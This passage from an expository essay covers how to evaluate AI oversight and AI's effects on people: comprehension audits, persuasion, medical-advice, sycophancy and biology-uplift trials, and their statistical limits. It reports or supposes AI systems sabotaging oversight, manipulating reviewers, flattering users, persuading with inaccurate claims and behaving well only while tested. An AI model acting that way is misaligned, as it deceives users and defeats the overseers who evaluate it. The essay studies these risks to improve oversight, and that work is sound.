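Jain and colleagues give three reasons for keeping people involved even if AI raters become better overall. People may retain abilities that AI lacks, or at least have different weaknesses, which would make a human–AI team harder to fool. An AI rater capable of scheming might sabotage the oversight it was meant to provide. And because people are the authority on human values, they are by definition more accurate than AI on questions about what people want.

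One objection to the last reason is that a sufficiently capable AI could predict the verdict of a human committee reviewing a proposal, because the committee is a physical system. If the prediction were accurate, the meeting would be unnecessary. Holding it might even be more dangerous than relying on the prediction, because an AI system could manipulate the committee.

The objection is right that people can be the authority on a question without being consulted every time it comes up. A pollster who can predict an election to within a tenth of a point has little need for another survey. But establishing that the predictions are accurate takes verdicts from real people. As with a reward model, the predictions would also have to stay accurate on proposals that an AI system had selected because they scored well, which is a harder test than accuracy on ordinary proposals. Researchers would still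 need human participants for that test, though perhaps only for occasional samples.

People's judgments about values also vary with what they have read, how much time they have and how the question is framed. Anyone predicting a committee's judgment therefore has to specify which committee and under what conditions, and accurate prediction can't settle which conditions ought to count.

For factual questions, the objection suggests a possible way to improve selection. If a model could predict when people would correctly disagree with it, it could defer to them or correct its answer without consulting them. Shi and colleagues tried a version of this with a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B. They trained a predictor on past human and model results to choose between the two sources from the question alone. It chose people about 96% of the time and did not consistently outperform the better source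 alone. A larger model with more data might do better, but only if researchers first collect human and model verdicts on the same items.

### Testing whether people understand AI-produced research

Accuracy on separate items is a poor measure of oversight when AI agents carry out an entire research project. The people responsible might approve the result without knowing what the agents did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes directly testing whether these people understand the work, with consequences if they fail.

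An independent auditor would choose a piece of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it in advance. The people responsible would then attend a meeting at short notice, similar to a thesis defence and lasting perhaps 90 minutes. They could use AI tools to find and display material but not to produce answers. Every important aspect of the design, code and process would need at least one of them who could show a thorough understanding of it. The standard for results would be lower, and nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers often don't know.

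A serious gap would mean a failure, and the company could not release anything that depended on the work until its staff had remedied the gap. Not every project needs an audit for the system to work. If auditors choose projects at random and a share *f* of them would fail, the chance that *n* audits find at least one failure is:

chance = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of projects fail, 17 audits would find at least one failure 99% of the time. If 5% fail, the same chance would require 90 audits.

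An audit removes the assistant to measure what the person knows without it, rather than how accurate the team is. A team that gave correct verdicts would still fail if its human members understood nothing. People who explained their work perfectly could pass despite having drawn the wrong conclusion from it, since the proposed grading does not treat errors of scientific judgment as failures of comprehension. The audits are also limited by what the auditors can understand. *Comprehension Audits* predicts that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to follow it, and its procedure is meant for the problem of volume.

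No company has run such an audit yet. The available measurements come from open-source software projects, where the paper uses code review as a rough indicator of human attention. They cover 224 organizations and compare the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters ending in June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code by the end. Among changes with no detected AI use, the share that another person reviewed stayed at about 80%. But human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level for those changes, and to 36% for changes with detectable AI use.

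Comments per line may have fallen because there was more code to review, not because reviewers became careless. If they write as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code, the rate per line will drop to about 35% of what it was. Their attention would still be spread more thinly, which is a concern, but comments are an indirect sign of understanding, since someone can understand a change and have nothing to say about it. AI companies' internal practices may also differ from those of open-source projects.

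Everything else is still a proposal, including the grading standards, which the paper calls immature. The paper recommends a pilot at a leading AI company with at least 22 audits over three months, taking about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. Two auditors would grade each meeting separately, and they should agree at least 90% of the time. The pilot could show whether the audits are practical and the grades consistent. But if it found few gaps, nobody would know whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too easy to pass.

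The pilot could reduce that uncertainty by including people known not to understand the work. Engineers from another team could get a few days to study a project and then pose as its authors. If auditors couldn't tell them from the real authors, passing the audit would be weak evidence that someone understands the work.

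## Measuring what AI does to people

In the hospital's randomized trial of its chatbot against a printed leaflet, patients give no verdict on the chatbot, so the trial needs no answer key. Suppose 1,000 patients get the chatbot and 1,000 get the leaflet. Three months later, 780 people in the first group and 740 in the second are still collecting their medicine. The estimated effect is the difference between two averages:

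effect = average outcome with the system − average outcome without it

The difference here is 78% − 74%, or 4 percentage points. Because the chatbot was assigned at random, the two groups should otherwise be similar. The hospital can therefore attribute the difference to the chatbot, within a margin of error, without understanding how the chatbot caused it.

Tests of an AI system alone can't measure its effect on people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They separate how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges, and what judges do once they have its advice. A tool could predict better than judges and still not change their decisions if they disregard it. The evidence so far suggests that these tools have at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

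### Persuasion

To show that an AI system persuades people better than experts do, researchers have to let it try to persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments that did this, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on UK policy. They were then randomly assigned to chat by text with an AI model that argued for the position, a human persuader, or a model that discussed something non-political. They didn't learn whether their partner was human. After the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes, they rated their agreement again.

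The human persuaders had considerable advantages. One group came from the top tenth of 1,154 online workers in a persuasion tournament. Another was made up of 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's advantage (points) |
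|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI system that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They improved by about one point, which was not statistically significant. In an analysis that compared each group only with the AI persuaders in the same experiment, the gap was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

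No individual did better than AI either. The best human estimate was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. The estimation method pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average, which could hide an exceptional person. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, but chance alone would produce about 16.

AI's advantage depended on the medium. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The models were therefore superhuman at persuading strangers in a fast text chat. The experiments don't show how persuasive the models would be in a spoken conversation, or against a friend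 the listener trusts.

The models also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits, compared with 12 with them. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants barely noticed falsehoods. Their impression that a partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05).

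These participants would have been nearly useless for judging accuracy, but they still supplied good data on persuasion, because a change in attitude is real even if a false claim caused it. The evidence on the accuracy of the claims, which came from an automated fact-checker, is weaker.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model increased it by 21.3 pence.

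Greater ability made these effects easier to measure. If responses vary equally, the number of participants a trial needs falls with the square of the effect. In the first experiment, AI shifted attitudes about 2.7 times as far as random online workers did, so researchers could detect its effect with less than a seventh as many conversations. But when people evaluate AI, a better system usually makes their judgments less informative.

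### Medical advice

A model can be good at answering medical questions without helping its users answer them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations they might face at home. Participants chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten situations, and four others had drawn up lists of the relevant conditions. The study randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

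Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people who used the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

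GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the whole description, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with users. In a sample of 30 transcripts across the three models, 16 users left important details out of their first message, and only 7 of them added more later. Users also failed to pick out the good suggestions. Of the conditions the models mentioned, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those that users listed at the end.

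Tests without human participants would have missed this. Bean and colleagues also gave the models exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching situation. The researchers then replaced the participants with AI models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results only weakly predicted which situations people would find hard.

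The three models are old, and a newer one might prompt users for the missing symptoms. If so, its users should do better, but a higher exam score for the model would not show that they do.

Although the participants were the people affected, this study did need an answer key, because it measured whether they made the *right* decision. If the model were more accurate than the seven doctors, the key would sometimes mark good advice as bad. Researchers could avoid this by measuring a result that doesn't depend on anyone's diagnosis, such as how many patients end up in intensive care, but they would need many more participants and a much longer study.

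### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them excessively. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common it is. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

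Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticized their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

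| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone of the reply | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the supposed source | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The figures are differences between the sycophantic condition and the other condition on seven-point scales. It made no significant difference whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, or whether participants believed a person had written it.

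Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering replies. In the two experiments in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), they rated these replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more inclined to use it again.

A developer who treated the participants as evaluators would conclude from these ratings that the sycophantic model was better, but someone who looked at the same people's willingness to apologize might well conclude that it was worse. This conflict is visible even if no expert decides which replies were accurate.

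Whether the effect is harmful, though, depends partly on who was at fault. The forum's users had found the person at fault in the imagined conflicts, but nobody outside the real conflicts judged who was to blame, so some participants in those may have been right not to apologize. The experiments also measured intentions, which people don't always act on. Both groups in each experiment received a reply, so the results compare two kinds of advice and can't show whether either is better than no advice.

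### Novices in a biology laboratory

Governments and AI companies worry that AI models could help untrained people acquire dangerous biological skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on tasks chosen to represent such skills. They were randomly divided into a group of 77 with access to leading AI models and the internet, and a group of 76 with access to the internet alone. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

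The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few successes, this is weak evidence that AI didn't help. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Researchers would need roughly 320 people per group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% at the usual significance level.

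Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. Both predictions were far too high, which is a good reason to run such trials instead of asking specialists what would happen.

Other results point to a modest benefit. Participants with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so its result is less convincing than a planned one.

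### Outcomes that a system can shift

More capable systems can still make outcome studies less reliable, because a system that becomes better at pleasing people can raise its satisfaction ratings without helping them more. A likely example comes from the canvassing experiment, where participants rated the AI model above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how their partner had approached them. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that these ratings partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

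Researchers can measure behaviour instead, as the donation experiment did, and they can also measure effects again later. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants from the first three experiments, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who responded, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. AI was still ahead, but treating its immediate effect as lasting would have overestimated the lasting effect almost sevenfold. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, participants who had talked to the AI model or a canvasser did not give a detectably larger share of a new £1 bonus than the control group did.

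Researchers can also get the outcome from a third party. In a study of sycophancy, they could ask the other person in the conflict whether the participant ever apologized. Pharmacy records have the same advantage, because they don't depend on how much the patient likes the chatbot.

An AI system could influence any of these outcomes. A persuasive chatbot could frighten patients into collecting medicine they don't need, which would improve the pharmacy records while leaving the patients worse off. The risk is greatest if developers train the system on the same outcome the study measures, so the hospital could keep the pharmacy records out of training. It could also count side effects and emergency admissions.

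### Control groups without AI

A trial needs people who agree to go without the AI system, and fewer people agree as AI becomes more useful. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, an organization that studies the capabilities of AI systems, had developers list tasks from their own software projects and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took about 20% longer with AI, which few people had expected from tools that developers were eager to use.

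METR began a new experiment with more developers and newer tools in August 2025. Six months later, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had returned from the first experiment and 4% less for new recruits, though neither figure was statistically distinguishable from no effect. METR also announced that the results were an unreliable guide to AI's current effect. More developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the estimates probably understated the benefit.

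This bias can be large. Suppose AI would save 40 of 100 developers half their time and the other 60 only 5%. The average saving is 23%. If 30 of the 40 who benefit most refuse to take part, the average among the remaining 70 is about 11%. Better tools would probably increase both the benefit and the number of refusals, so the estimate could stay low while the true effect grew.

Researchers can put bounds on the error by counting the people who refuse and calculating how much they could change the result. If those 30 developers would each save between 0 and 60% of their time, the average saving for all 100 must lie between 8% and 26%, which is a wide range.

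Even people who agree to go without AI may not manage it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that search engines now include AI, and that participants may use commercial tools after hours or exchange information with people in the other group. If a share *c* of the control group gets the full benefit of AI anyway, and AI helps everyone equally, then:

measured effect = (1 − c) × true effect

Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the laboratory's devices and network. Four of the 76 people in the control group reported occasional AI use, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. If half of a control group used AI at home, the measured effect would shrink by half.

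A trial can also do without an AI-free group. In Cheng's experiments, every participant received a reply, and only the kind of reply differed. A hospital could similarly compare its current chatbot with the next version, without taking the chatbot away from any patient. This would measure what the new version adds, but not whether patients would be better off without a chatbot. Researchers who want to know that would do best to run a trial with an AI-free group before most people depend on chatbots.

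Another possible solution is to let the control group use any source it likes, as Bean's did. As more people turn to AI for medical questions, more of such a group would be AI users. It would still show what patients do without the new system, which is usually what a hospital needs to know.

### Models that change before the results appear

Hong's trial ended in August 2025, and the results came out the following February. Two companies released new models during the last weeks of the trial, and participants could use them at once, so the results reflect a changing mixture of models. The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed had the same complaint about trials of this kind.

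If a trial finds that a model helps novices a great deal, the finding remains useful as a minimum, because later models will probably help at least as much. A finding that a model doesn't help can be out of date by the next release. Hong and colleagues therefore caution against using their results to estimate the worst that leading AI systems could do. Developers can also make either kind of finding out of date by correcting the behaviour it measured, as they could with sycophancy.

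The obvious remedy is to repeat the same procedure with each important new model. Randomized trials are already rare because they cost so much, as Bo and colleagues note, so this would probably require a permanent platform and a standing pool of participants. Hackenburg's experiments came close to this, using six models from four companies between October 2025 and May 2026, and the effects varied little from one experiment to the next.

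Knowing why an effect occurs also helps. If the number of claims drives persuasion, researchers could count the claims a new model makes in a few conversations, predict its effect and check that prediction in a small trial. They would first need to vary the number of claims directly, since the current evidence for this explanation is mostly correlational.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and argues that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests make no sense for studies of how much AI helps people. It recommends that researchers instead describe in detail how AI changes what participants do, because regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Such descriptions tend to stay useful as models change. For example, the finding that patients leave out important symptoms will probably apply to several generations of chatbots.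 But a company deciding whether to release a model faces something close to a yes-or-no question, and a description of eight people's behaviour won't show how much the model raises the chance of success. *STREAM (ChemBio)* more modestly recommends that researchers with a small sample state what their study has too little power to show.

### Harms too rare to sample

If none of a study's *n* participants suffers a particular harm, the true rate of that harm could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. A trial with 1,000 patients and no serious injuries is therefore compatible with a rate of 3 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million patients, none of them seriously injured. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so even a one-in-a-million harm could affect hundreds of them.

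Researchers can't run trials of the worst harms, so they have to study harmless substitutes, as they do when they test dangerous AI agents. Hong's participants worked on tasks that represent dangerous skills, and Cheng's live chats concerned fairly minor conflicts. The results are evidence about the real danger only if the substitute resembles it closely enough.

Averages are also a problem when a single person could cause a catastrophe. Nine of Hong's 153 participants completed the core sequence. An AI system that did nothing for the typical novice but helped one unusually able person in a thousand would hardly change the average success rate, and a trial of this size would probably include no such person. Researchers could deliberately recruit more capable participants and report their results separately.

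Drug regulators have long collected reports after a drug goes on sale to catch side effects too rare to show up in trials. A hospital could do the same with its chatbot, but such reports are little help against a disaster that affects everyone at once.

### What a good average leaves open

In the hospital's trial, 780 patients in the chatbot group kept collecting their medicine, compared with 740 in the leaflet group. The chatbot may have persuaded 40 patients to continue and discouraged nobody, or persuaded 100 and discouraged 60. The hospital can't tell which happened because it never sees what the same patient would have done in the other group. Comparing subgroups helps a little. Hackenburg and colleagues found a significant advantage for AI in 45 of 49 subgroups, but two people in the same subgroup can still react in opposite ways.

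A good outcome also reveals little about how the system achieved it. One chatbot might keep patients on their medicine by explaining the benefits accurately, and another by inventing alarming statistics. If both raised the collection rate by four percentage points, the pharmacy records would look the same. In the persuasion experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in attitude.

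A trial can also fail to reveal a system's aims. Suppose the chatbot had a hidden tendency to recommend one company's drug whenever two drugs were equally suitable. Patients would be just as likely to collect their medicine and would recover just as well, so the trial would find no fault, even though the chatbot was serving an interest that neither the patients nor the hospital had agreed to. A system that could recognize a trial might even behave well during the trial and differently afterwards.

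The hospital might discover the bias by checking which drugs the chatbot recommends, if somebody thought to. It would then need specialists to confirm that the drugs were equally suitable, but a chatbot that knew more than the specialists could have had a good medical reason for its choice.
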